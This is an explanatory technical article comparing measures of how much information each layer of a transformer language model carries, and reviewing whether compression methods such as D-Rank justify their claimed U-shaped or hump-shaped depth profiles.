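# How much information each layer of a transformer language model carries, and whether the profile across depth is U-shaped

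## What the "information density" of a layer can mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and makes predictions about it, most often which word comes next. It has a stack of layers, from a dozen in the smallest well-known models to more than a hundred in some of the largest. The layers share one design but have different weights, the numbers learned in training. They may also differ in how much information they carry. This matters to engineers who want to shrink a model, because a layer that carries little information should tolerate more compression. It also matters to researchers who use a model's internal vectors for search or classification, because they have to choose which layer to take the vectors from.

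Researchers usually compare layers by plotting a depth profile, a curve of some measured quantity against layer number. Published profiles conflict, partly because researchers measure different things under similar names. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "information density" for the number of directions a weight matrix effectively uses. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) uses the same phrase for the number of bits each stored weight needs. Other groups measure the vectors a model computes for a given text rather than its weights.

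### Layers, encoders and decoders

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, every such vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer then updates all the vectors in two steps. The attention step adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of material from other tokens. The feed-forward step adds the output of a small network that works on each token separately. The following equations simplify the ones in Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Here $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ on entering layer $\ell$:

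$$z_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attention}^{(\ell)}\big(x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(\ell+1)} = z_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FeedForward}^{(\ell)}\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Both steps add to the vector rather than replace it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vectors in it are activations (or hidden states), which change with every input, unlike the weights. For a text of $T$ tokens, the vectors at layer $\ell$ form the rows of a $T \times d$ matrix $X^{(\ell)}$, and most of the measures below are properties of that matrix.

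The equations describe a decoder, the type of transformer used in GPT, Llama and nearly all current chat models. A decoder learns to predict the next token, so a causal mask restricts each token's attention to itself and the tokens before it. The first token's vector therefore never contains information about the rest of the text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder. It learns to fill in hidden words in a sentence, and its attention runs in both directions, so every position can draw on every other. Encoders and decoders also have different depth profiles.

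### Why Shannon's measure gives a flat line

Information theory already has a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The mutual information between a representation $R$ and some property $A$ of the text is

$$I(R; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid R),$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of $A$, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(A \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. An obvious plan would be to compute the mutual information between the input text $S$ and the activations $X^{(\ell)}$ at every layer and plot the result.

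The plot would show very little. Each layer is a deterministic function of the one before it, and by the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source: $I(S; X^{(\ell+1)}) \le I(S; X^{(\ell)})$. The curve can therefore stay level or fall but never rise, which rules out both a peak in the middle and a U shape.

In decoders it does not fall either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. (An injective function never sends two inputs to the same output.) The proof treats the model as a function of its weights. With smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The squared distance between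 two prompts' last-token vectors is then also a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts, for instance by setting an attention head to copy the first mismatching token into the last position. So, with probability one, a randomly initialized model gives no two prompts the same vector.

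Nikolaou and colleagues also rule out training moving the weights into the exceptional set. They show that, outside another set of measure zero, a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. The weights therefore still have a probability density after any finite number of steps, and the argument for random weights still applies. Because the last vector is a function of the full matrix at any earlier layer, two different prompts cannot produce the same matrix at any layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) concludes from this that the hidden states carry exactly the same information as the tokens.

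One can construct exceptions to the theorem. For example, if two vocabulary items have identical starting vectors, prompts that differ only in those items will collide. The theorem also doesn't cover rounded weights or non-smooth activation functions. Experiments suggest that these limits matter little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several model families and found no collisions at any layer. They also found none after rounding the weights to four or eight bits. They then wrote an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt token by token from one layer's activations. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts exactly.

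Before the first attention step, a single token's vector encodes only that token and perhaps its position, so it carries no more information about the surrounding text than the token itself does ("Angeles" makes "Los" likely). Attention then adds information about the context, which in a decoder is only the preceding text. In exact arithmetic, none of this information is lost, since the last token's vector alone identifies the whole prompt. Real models, however, compute with finite precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values, and each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, as in Llama-3.1-8B, supplies about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share one. This loss probably matters little for most uses, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish and ordinary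 text has far fewer bits per token.

If the total information is constant, layers can differ only in how that information is arranged. Mutual information does not depend on the distance between vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts in the collision test were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart at the middle and 0.620 apart at the end, though part of that growth may only reflect longer vectors. These layers are equal by Shannon's measure, but any noise would make the first much harder for a classifier to use. The measures that researchers plot against depth all describe arrangement: how many directions the vectors fill, how strongly one direction dominates, or how much a simple classifier can extract.

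### Measures built on singular values

The most common measures start from the singular values of a matrix. Multiplying a vector by any matrix rotates it, stretches it along perpendicular axes and rotates it again, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$ are the stretch factors. For a matrix of activations, $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared length of the token vectors along the $j$-th principal direction. If the average vector is first subtracted from every row, these squares are proportional to the variance along each direction.

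**Effective rank.** The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero. That count is of little use for noisy data, where a value of 0.0001 counts as much as a value of 100. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous substitute for signal processing. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, treat the results as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

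$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

The result ranges from 1, when only one singular value is non-zero, to the ordinary rank, when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Rotating the matrix or multiplying it by a constant does not change it. The value is high when the matrix uses many directions about equally and low when most of its directions are nearly redundant.

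**Matrix-based entropy.** Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, work with the eigenvalues of the matrix $XX^\top$, which are the squares of the singular values of $X$. In the form they mostly use, the measure is

$$H(X) = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

The entropy is called prompt entropy when the rows are the tokens of one prompt, and a high value means that the token vectors spread out in many directions. Dataset entropy instead uses the average vector of each prompt as a row, so a high value means that different prompts are well separated. The two can disagree, because the tokens within each prompt could be close together while the prompt averages are far apart. Neither can exceed the logarithm of the number of rows. A long prompt therefore tends to have higher prompt entropy than a short one, and some researchers divide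 by the maximum before comparing values.

**Anisotropy.** Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, keep only the largest share:

$$\mathrm{anisotropy}(X) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

A value near 1 means that almost all the variance lies along one line. The lowest possible value is 1 divided by the number of directions. Older work often measured anisotropy by the average cosine between pairs of vectors, $\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i, x_j)$, which is high when the vectors all point roughly the same way. The two measures can differ a great deal. For example, a round cloud of points far from the origin has an average cosine close to 1, but no direction dominates after subtracting the mean. Razzhigaev and colleagues subtract the mean and pool at least 4,096 vectors from many passages. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the same ratio on the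 tokens of a single prompt and do not subtract the mean, so results reported as "anisotropy" are not always comparable.

**Stable rank.** The stable rank is the reciprocal of this ratio, $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 / \sigma_1^2$. Xu computes it for weight matrices. A high stable rank indicates that no single direction dominates, so reducing the matrix to a few directions would lose a lot.

### One name for two quantities

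Roy and Vetterli define effective rank using the singular values directly, while matrix-based entropy uses their squares. Many researchers also call the exponential of this entropy effective rank. 苏剑林 (2025) notes in *Matrix Effective Rank* that there is no unified definition and that both versions are often used. Mi and colleagues use the squared singular values.

For example, suppose a matrix has the singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing them by their sum, 13, gives shares of 0.769, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.077, with an entropy of 0.794 and an effective rank of 2.21, or a little over two directions in use. Dividing their squares by the sum of the squares, 103, gives shares of 0.971, 0.0097, 0.0097 and 0.0097, with an entropy of 0.164 and an effective rank of 1.18, or hardly more than one direction.

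| Measure | Calculation for 10, 1, 1, 1 | Value | Possible range with four non-zero values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | count of non-zero values | 4 | 4 |
| Effective rank, direct | exponential of the entropy of 10/13, 1/13, 1/13, 1/13 | 2.21 | 1 to 4 |
| Effective rank, squared | exponential of the entropy of 100/103, 1/103, 1/103, 1/103 | 1.18 | 1 to 4 |
| Stable rank | 103/100 | 1.03 | 1 to 4 |
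| Matrix-based entropy | entropy of 100/103, 1/103, 1/103, 1/103 | 0.16 | 0 to 1.39 |
| Anisotropy | 100/103 | 0.97 | 0.25 to 1 |

Squaring gives the largest singular values more weight, so the squared version never exceeds the direct one. The two versions can also rank matrices differently. For example, one matrix might have one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, while another has forty equal ones. The direct version gives about 89 for the first matrix and 40 for the second, but the squared version gives 20 and 40. If these were two layers of one model, the choice of definition would determine which layer counted as richer, and it could even invert the whole profile across depth.

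The ambiguity has caused at least one published error. Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that the effective rank, for which they cite Roy and Vetterli, is at most the exponential of the matrix-based entropy. Under Roy and Vetterli's definition, the example above is a counterexample, because its effective rank is 2.21 and the exponential of its entropy is 1.18. In general, the inequality is reversed. The proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both sum to one, which is possible only when exactly one singular value is non-zero. The error does not affect the entropies that Skean and colleagues measured.

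### What applies to weights

Most of these formulas work on any matrix, so they can be applied to a layer's weights as well as its activations, but the results mean different things. A spread-out spectrum in the activations shows that the vectors for a given text fill many directions, while in the weights it shows that the layer can transform many directions, whether or not any text uses them. Mi and colleagues combine the two by multiplying each weight matrix by a matrix derived from the model's activations on sample text (the calibration data) and computing the effective rank of the product. A high value indicates that a low-rank approximation of the layer would need many singular values to reproduce its behaviour on similar text.

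Xu measures information density in bits per parameter by splitting each 16-bit weight into its sign, exponent and mantissa, computing the Shannon entropy of each part over all the weights of a model, and adding the three. Typical totals are 10 to 12 bits, because the exponents cluster in a narrow range. A high total indicates that lossless compression could save little space. The total depends only on how often each value occurs, not on directions, so shuffling the weights at random would ruin the model without changing the total.

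### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

Singular values measure how far points spread along straight lines, while intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its neighbors. Points along a tangled wire spread in all three dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each one.

Razzhigaev and colleagues estimate it with a method that needs only two distances for each point, $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to the next nearest. If the points are about evenly dense at that scale, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows a known distribution, from which the dimension $d$ can be read off:

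$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\frac{\log\big(1 - F(\mu)\big)}{\log \mu}.$$

On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions only about one point in a thousand does, because volume grows much faster with distance. Intrinsic dimension is estimated by fitting a line to the observed ratios of these two distances. A high value indicates that the vectors vary in many independent ways within a small neighbourhood. Since the method ignores points beyond the second neighbour, a layer can have a low effective rank and a high intrinsic dimension, or the reverse.

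### Usable information

None of the measures so far refers to what the information is about. A layer filled with random noise would score very well on effective rank. Usable information, also known as $\mathcal{V}$-information, brings the subject matter back in. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, define it by restricting who does the reading. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Then

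$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left(\log \frac{1}{q(a \mid r)}\right).$$

The last expression is the average prediction error, in bits, of the best predictor in the set. If the set contains every possible predictor, the whole quantity equals the mutual information, and otherwise it can only be smaller. In practice, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a layer's activations and use its error to estimate the best predictor's error. A high value of the whole quantity indicates that a predictor of that type can recover the property from that layer.

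The data-processing inequality does not hold for this measure, so it can rise from one layer to the next. For example, if a layer carries two random bits $a$ and $b$, a linear classifier can only guess whether they differ, so the usable information about that property is 0 bits. If the next layer passes on both bits and their product $ab$, a linear classifier can compute $a + b - 2ab$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The usable information is then 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

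Pimentel and colleagues report a real case of the same gap. They estimate that an English sentence in their data contains 31.2 bits about its grammatical tree, and they treat this figure as constant across contextual representations. A probe with the form of an attention head extracted 28.0 bits from the best layer of BERT. A more restricted probe, in which two of the head's matrices had to be equal, extracted only 23 bits from the best layer of any English model. The amount of usable information therefore depends on the property and the type of probe as well as the layer.

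### Dips and humps

One common shape for a plot of information density from the first layer to the last is a U. The curve starts high, drops, stays low through the middle layers and rises again near the end. We can call this a "dip". The opposite shape, a "hump", starts low, rises in the middle layers and falls towards the end.

A dip in one measure can be the same fact as a hump in another. Skean and colleagues found a strong dip in the prompt entropy of Pythia-410M, a small open decoder, while the entropy of BERT stayed high throughout. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a hump in anisotropy in every decoder they examined and fairly level curves in the encoders. Anisotropy is the largest of the shares $q_j$, and matrix-based entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, so when one share approaches 1 the entropy has to approach 0. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the exact limit. If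 the largest share is at least $p$ (and $p$ is no less than $1/r$), then

$$H(X) \le p\log\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p}.$$

With 1,000 directions and an anisotropy of 0.97, the entropy is at most 0.34, against a maximum of 6.91, and the squared effective rank is at most 1.41. One row much longer than all the others, a massive activation, is enough to produce an anisotropy this high. Moderate values constrain the squared effective rank less. An anisotropy of 0.5 allows a squared effective rank of 2, if one other direction takes the remaining half, or 63, if the remainder spreads evenly over the other 999.

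Published descriptions sometimes confuse a hump with a U shape. Mi and colleagues write that middle layers hold richer information than early and late ones, which is a hump, but call the pattern U-shaped. One of the two works they cite for it, *The Shape of Learning*, reports a hump in anisotropy, which means that the activations of the middle layers concentrate on fewer directions. This would normally appear as a dip in effective rank, which Mi and colleagues use for their own measurements.

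## The view that middle layers carry the most, judged by their weights

The argument that middle layers carry the most information comes mainly from engineers who compress models. LLaMA-7B, a decoder that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and takes up about 13 GB at 16 bits per weight. A common way to shrink such a model is to replace each large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. If the original matrix is $m \times n$, the thin ones are $m \times k$ and $k \times n$, and together they store $k(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this saves space when $k$ is below 2,048. An engineer has to choose $k$, the rank of the compressed matrix, for every matrix in the model.

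Most earlier methods shrank every layer by the same proportion. Mi and colleagues think this wastes space on layers that carry little information. Their method, D-Rank, estimates the effective rank of each part of the model, treats it as that part's information density, and keeps more rank in the denser parts. Their figures for LLaMA-7B rise from the early layers to a peak and then fall, forming a lopsided hump.

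### How D-Rank measures density and divides the budget

The procedure starts with calibration data. Mi and colleagues run 256 passages of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model and record the vectors that enter each weight matrix $W$ as the rows of a matrix $X$. The Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, then gives a square matrix $S$ with $S^\top S = X^\top X$. (The paper prints $SS^\top = \mathrm{cholesky}(X^\top X)$, apparently a slip.) They multiply the weights by $S$ and take the singular values of the product. The reason for this step is that

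$$(SW)^\top (SW) = W^\top X^\top X W = (XW)^\top (XW),$$

so $SW$ has the same singular values as $XW$, the outputs that the matrix produces on the calibration text. The best approximation of rank $k$ keeps the $k$ largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. Truncating $SW$ therefore does the least possible damage to the layer's outputs on that text.

Truncating $W$ directly ignores which inputs occur in practice, and the truncated model predicts text very badly. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token. A perplexity of 10 is the same uncertainty as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters by plain truncation raises its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.68 to 20,061.

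By the same identity, the effective rank of $SW$ for a single layer equals the effective rank of the layer's outputs. "Information density" here therefore depends on both the weights and the calibration text, and is only loosely a measure of the weights.

In the main LLaMA-7B experiments, Mi and colleagues put the matrices of two neighbouring layers side by side and compress them together, so the 32 layers form 16 groups. The two layers share a set of basis vectors, but each keeps its own coefficients. Because both layers also share one $S$, the match with their real outputs is looser than in the single-layer case. The effective rank $R_g$ of each group $g$ is computed from squared singular values.

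To divide the parameter budget $B$, they minimize a total penalty over the ranks $k_g$:

$$\min_{k_1,\dots,k_G}\ \sum_g \frac{R_g}{k_g} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_g k_g\,\omega = B.$$

Here $\omega$ is the number of parameters that one more unit of rank costs. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and setting each derivative to zero gives $-R_g/k_g^2 + \lambda\omega = 0$, and hence

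$$k_g = \frac{B}{\omega}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{R_g}}{\sum_j \sqrt{R_j}}.$$

So the rank each group keeps is proportional to the square root of its effective rank. The square root follows from the penalty $R_g/k_g$, which Mi and colleagues assume rather than derive. A penalty of $R_g/k_g^2$ would give a cube root. The real error depends on the singular values that the truncation discards, which can differ a lot between two groups with the same effective rank.

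In its last step, D-Rank moves rank from the query and key matrices to the value matrices. Attention uses these three types of matrix to turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys together determine how strongly each token attends to the others, and the values are what attention then passes on. D-Rank takes a fraction $\beta$ of the rank of every query and key matrix, pools it, and divides it equally among the value matrices. The best results mostly came with $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.4.

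### The figures for LLaMA-7B

The table below gives the effective ranks that Mi and colleagues report for seven of the 16 groups. The last column applies their square-root rule to the value matrices.

| Group | Layers | Value | Key | Query | Rank kept by value matrices, relative to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 118 | 6 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5–6 | 592 | 8 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 13–14 | 778 | 12 | 33 | 2.6 |
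| 10 | 19–20 | 1,026 | 15 | 24 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 23–24 | 973 | 12 | 25 | 2.9 |
| 14 | 27–28 | 1,148 | 11 | 29 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 31–32 | 846 | 10 | 23 | 2.7 |

The clearest pattern is that the value matrices use hundreds of directions out of a possible 4,096, while the key matrices never use more than about 15. In *KV-CoRE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the effective rank of the key and value vectors themselves in newer models (Qwen3, Mistral, Gemma and Phi-3), using five English datasets and questions in 15 other languages. Keys had a substantially lower effective rank than values in every model and dataset. The researchers computed effective rank from unsquared singular values, so the gap does not depend on squaring.

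There is also strong evidence for a difference across depth at the start of the model. The effective rank of the value matrices is about five times as high in layers 5 and 6 as in layers 1 and 2, and nearly ten times as high at the peak. The allocated ranks differ less because the allocation uses the square root of the effective rank, so group 14 gets $\sqrt{1148/118} \approx 3.1$ times the rank of group 1.

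The evidence that late layers carry little information is much weaker. The value matrices peak at layers 27 and 28 of 32, well past the middle. The figure for the last group is 846, about seven times that of the first group and higher than that of group 7, near the centre of the model. Under the square-root rule, group 14, the peak, gets only 16% more rank than group 16, the last. The value column looks more like a steep rise followed by a modest drop than a hump centred on the middle. The query and key columns are closer to such a hump, with peaks at layers 13–14 and 19–20, but their numbers are small.

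The table also omits nine groups, and the low point or the peak could be among them. It has no figures for the feed-forward matrices, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in each LLaMA-7B layer. We would want both sets of figures before drawing conclusions about whole layers.

### How much better the compressed models are

The natural comparison is with two earlier methods. SVD-LLM compresses each layer separately, using the same kind of calibration. Basis Sharing adds the grouping of neighbouring layers. Both keep the compression ratio the same throughout. D-Rank is essentially Basis Sharing with the two changes to the ranks, across depth and between types of matrix. These are the perplexities for LLaMA-7B, with WikiText-2 as calibration data (C4 is a large collection of web pages):

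| Parameters removed | SVD-LLM, WikiText-2 | Basis Sharing, WikiText-2 | D-Rank, WikiText-2 | SVD-LLM, C4 | Basis Sharing, C4 | D-Rank, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.94 | 7.74 | 7.45 | 15.93 | 15.03 | 13.73 |
| 30% | 9.56 | 9.25 | 8.97 | 25.11 | 22.46 | 20.44 |
| 40% | 13.11 | 12.39 | 11.99 | 49.83 | 41.28 | 37.22 |
| 50% | 23.97 | 20.00 | 19.82 | 118.57 | 88.44 | 80.69 |

D-Rank's perplexity is 1 to 4% below that of Basis Sharing on WikiText-2 and 9 to 10% below it on C4. With 20% of the parameters removed, D-Rank also lowers WikiText-2 perplexity in other models, from 6.47 to 6.30 for LLaMA-13B, from 5.47 to 5.33 for LLaMA-30B and from 7.57 to 7.41 for Mistral-7B. On seven reasoning tests, LLaMA-7B compressed by 20% averages 0.49 with D-Rank and 0.48 with Basis Sharing. The uncompressed model's seven scores average 0.52, although the paper prints the average as 0.47, which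 would mean that compression improved the model.

The largest gain that Mi and colleagues advertise for D-Rank is on C4, where it lowers the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B from 60.08 with Basis Sharing to 44.87. But the Basis Sharing figure comes from groups of five layers, which is a poor setting for this model. On WikiText-2, Basis Sharing gives a perplexity of 17.09 with groups of five and 14.70 with groups of two. D-Rank gives 13.68 there, so it still does better than Basis Sharing with groups of two, but by a smaller margin.

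These improvements are real, but they don't show that the hump caused them. Every reported version of D-Rank both varies the ranks across depth and moves rank to the value matrices. Mi and colleagues vary $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.45 but never set it to zero, so they don't test the depth allocation alone. They also don't test the shift to value matrices with equal ranks across depth.

In the sweep over $\beta$, with half the parameters removed and two layers per group, D-Rank has a perplexity of 20.19 at $\beta = 0.2$, slightly worse than the 19.99 of Basis Sharing. It beats Basis Sharing only when $\beta$ is at least 0.3. With three or four layers per group, D-Rank is already better at $\beta = 0.2$. So the shift between types of matrix seems to account for at least part of the gain, and possibly all of it with two layers per group.

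The shift also reduces the relative differences in rank across depth. Suppose the seven printed groups were the whole model and queries, keys and values started with equal totals. Before the shift, the value matrices of group 1 would keep 40% of the average rank and those of group 14 would keep 125%. At $\beta = 0.3$, every group of value matrices would gain another 60% of the average. Group 1 would rise to 100%, the same rank as under a uniform allocation, and group 14 to 185%. The ratio between them would fall from 3.1 to about 1.85.

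### Where the "U-shaped" claim comes from

Mi and colleagues say their table confirms a "U-shaped" pattern already known from two earlier papers. We don't think either earlier paper supports that pattern.

One is the study by Razzhigaev and colleagues, whose hump in anisotropy points the other way, as noted earlier.

The other is *An Information-theoretic Multi-task Representation Learning Framework for Natural Language Understanding*, in which Hu, Wei and colleagues (2025) train BERT and a related encoder, RoBERTa, on six tweet-classification tasks at once, such as detecting irony or hate speech. Their training objective rewards the shared representation for keeping information about the input, and penalizes each task's output for keeping information that the task doesn't need. The paper reports no layer-by-layer measurements in its main text or appendix. The closest thing to a profile is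 a plot of mutual information across training epochs, which compares the input, the shared representation and the task outputs.

The evidence for the hump is therefore the LLaMA-7B measurements themselves. They don't necessarily contradict the anisotropy result, because the two groups measured different matrices. Razzhigaev and colleagues used the vectors that pass from layer to layer, while D-Rank uses the products of such vectors with a weight matrix. LLaMA also rescales every token's vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the attention matrices, so a few very long vectors can no longer dominate. The value matrix can then also shrink a strong direction or amplify weak ones. The middle layers could well have concentrated activations and spread-out values at the same time.

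### Dense layers may not be the important ones

D-Rank assumes that a layer with a high effective rank should get more of the budget. Whether it should depends on how much error compression introduces into the layer's outputs and how much that error harms the model's final predictions. Effective rank gives information only about the first.

In *Swift-SVD*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute the singular values of $XW$ directly, by summing $(XW)^\top XW$ over the calibration text and finding the eigenvalues of the sum. $XW$ is in effect the matrix that D-Rank uses, but they use the unsquared version of effective rank. They compare each layer's effective rank with an importance score, taken from research on removing whole layers, that estimates how much the layer contributes to the model's performance. In Mistral-7B, layers with high importance tended to have lower effective rank across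 all seven types of weight matrix. They report a similar negative relation in other models, but say only that it "can" occur.

If this holds in general, an allocation by effective rank takes capacity away from the layers where errors do the most harm. Qi and colleagues therefore combine the two signals. Every layer keeps at least half of the uniform rank, and the rest goes out in proportion to a score

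$$s_i = \beta_i^{\,\alpha}\,\big(\log(e + \epsilon_i)\big)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the layer's importance, rescaled to lie between 1 and 2 (and unrelated to D-Rank's $\beta$), and $\epsilon_i$ is the error that uniform compression would cause in its outputs. They try 11 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and keep the one that works best on a validation set.

Their experiments come closer than D-Rank's to isolating the effect of allocation across depth. These are perplexities on C4 with 20% of the parameters removed:

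| How the layers share the budget | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | OPT-6.7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rank everywhere | 11.42 | 12.54 | 17.93 | 12.80 |
| By output error, no minimum | 16.04 | 22.16 | 20.69 | 22.87 |
| By importance, no minimum | 14.88 | 17.30 | 18.94 | 22.50 |
| By output error, half guaranteed | 11.78 | 13.74 | 15.66 | 11.67 |
| By importance, half guaranteed | 11.73 | 13.27 | 14.74 | 11.48 |
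| Both, half guaranteed | 11.15 | 12.35 | 13.68 | 11.08 |

Without a guaranteed minimum, both kinds of unequal allocation did worse than uniform allocation in all four models. With the minimum, they helped OPT and Mistral but still slightly hurt the two LLaMA models. Only the combination beat uniform allocation in all four, by about 2% in LLaMA-7B. The comparison favored the combination, because it was selected from 11 candidates that included the pure strategies. We infer that varying rank by depth helps some models but has only a small benefit in LLaMA-7B, the model that showed the hump.

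None of the strategies in the table allocates by effective rank, so the results don't directly refute D-Rank. Output error grows with the size of a layer's outputs, and Qi and colleagues show singular values in LLaMA-7B as large as 100,000, so a few layers with large outputs can receive most of the budget. Effective rank avoids this problem because it ignores overall size. The square root also reduces the differences, but in the seven-group example above it would still leave the first value matrices with 40% of the average rank, below the 50% minimum that proved useful here.

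Swift-SVD, the newer method, does no better than D-Rank in the published results on LLaMA-7B either. With 20% of the parameters removed, and with calibration and test text from the same source, D-Rank reaches a perplexity of 7.45 on WikiText-2 and 11.07 on C4, while the best version of Swift-SVD reaches 7.84 and 11.15 (lower is better). The methods differ in several other ways, including D-Rank's grouping of layers and its shift of rank to the value matrices, so we can't tell from this comparison which theory of layers is right.

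### Predicting damage from the weights alone

Other researchers have studied what the singular values of the raw weights can predict without calibration text. Xu compressed Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion, using four methods based on singular values. Xu then tested 42 prepared formulas and 20 found by a search program to see which best predicted the loss of accuracy on six language tests.

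The most successful formula multiplied the compression ratio by the average stable rank of the weights. Its predictions for one method, ASVD, had a correlation of 0.890 with the actual loss when only attention matrices were compressed. The best correlation for feed-forward matrices was 0.839. In both cases, each prediction came from a formula fitted without that data point. Correlations were weaker for other methods, with plain truncation reaching 0.465 for attention matrices and 0.298 for feed-forward matrices. Perplexity was much harder to predict. The best overall correlation was 0.093, though some combinations of method and matrix type did better, up to 0.736.

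Xu explains the result with a bound on the error of any approximation of rank $k$. Since no singular value exceeds the largest, the top $k$ can hold at most a share $k/\rho_s$ of the total squared size, where $\rho_s$ is the stable rank. Even the best approximation discards all the other singular values, so its relative squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2} \ge 1 - \frac{k}{\rho_s}.$$

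The bound is correct but mostly uninformative at mild compression. Keeping 80% of the parameters of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means a rank of 1,638. Even a random matrix of that size has a stable rank of only about 1,024, so the right-hand side is negative and the bound allows an error of zero. The paper is also inconsistent about the compression ratio, which it defines as the share of parameters kept but treats as the share removed when explaining the product.

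We consider the correlations promising but not established. Each combination of method and matrix type has only 16 to 26 data points, and picking the best of some 60 formulas makes a high correlation easier to find by chance. Xu acknowledges that the study has no confidence intervals, no comparison with a simple formula that uses the compression ratio alone, and no test on other model families. The formula also averages over all of a model's layers, so it can suggest that models with more evenly spread weights are harder to compress, but it can't show which layers those weights are in.

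Researchers also disagree about which summary of the singular values to use. In Xu's comparison, formulas with stable rank predicted better on average than formulas with effective rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) prefers effective rank, on the grounds that it predicts how far a matrix can be compressed in practice. Stable rank can stay close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than many others that still matter. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2, although its ordinary rank is 101.

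The main experiment in *Spectral Weight Decay* raises a more basic doubt about effective rank as a measure of information. The paper trains a LLaMA-style model with 257 million parameters under a penalty that encourages the weights to have more concentrated singular values. At one setting, the penalty cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 but raised the validation loss by only 1.10%. A model can therefore predict text almost as well as another with more than twice its effective rank. Much of the effective rank of ordinary weights may reflect how training happened to spread out their singular values. The paper also plots effective rank across layers, but for a model trained with an even stronger penalty, so that profile would be a poor guide to ordinary models.

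### Heavy tails point to a different reading

Another line of work fits a power law $\rho(u) \propto u^{-\alpha}$ to the density of the largest eigenvalues $u$ of $W^\top W$, which are the squared singular values of $W$. A small exponent $\alpha$ means a heavy tail, with a few directions much stronger than the rest. Random weights do not have such tails, so proponents take them as a sign of correlations learned from data. They use the fitted exponents to find "under-trained" layers, which they then train at a different learning rate or prune more.

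On the heavy-tail view, a few dominant directions are a sign of learning, but on D-Rank's effective-rank view, the same concentration makes a layer redundant. The two views do not strictly contradict each other, because the exponent describes only the tail of the spectrum while effective rank describes all of it, and because D-Rank also includes the calibration text. Still, the same weight matrix could plausibly count as well trained by one measure and information-poor by the other.

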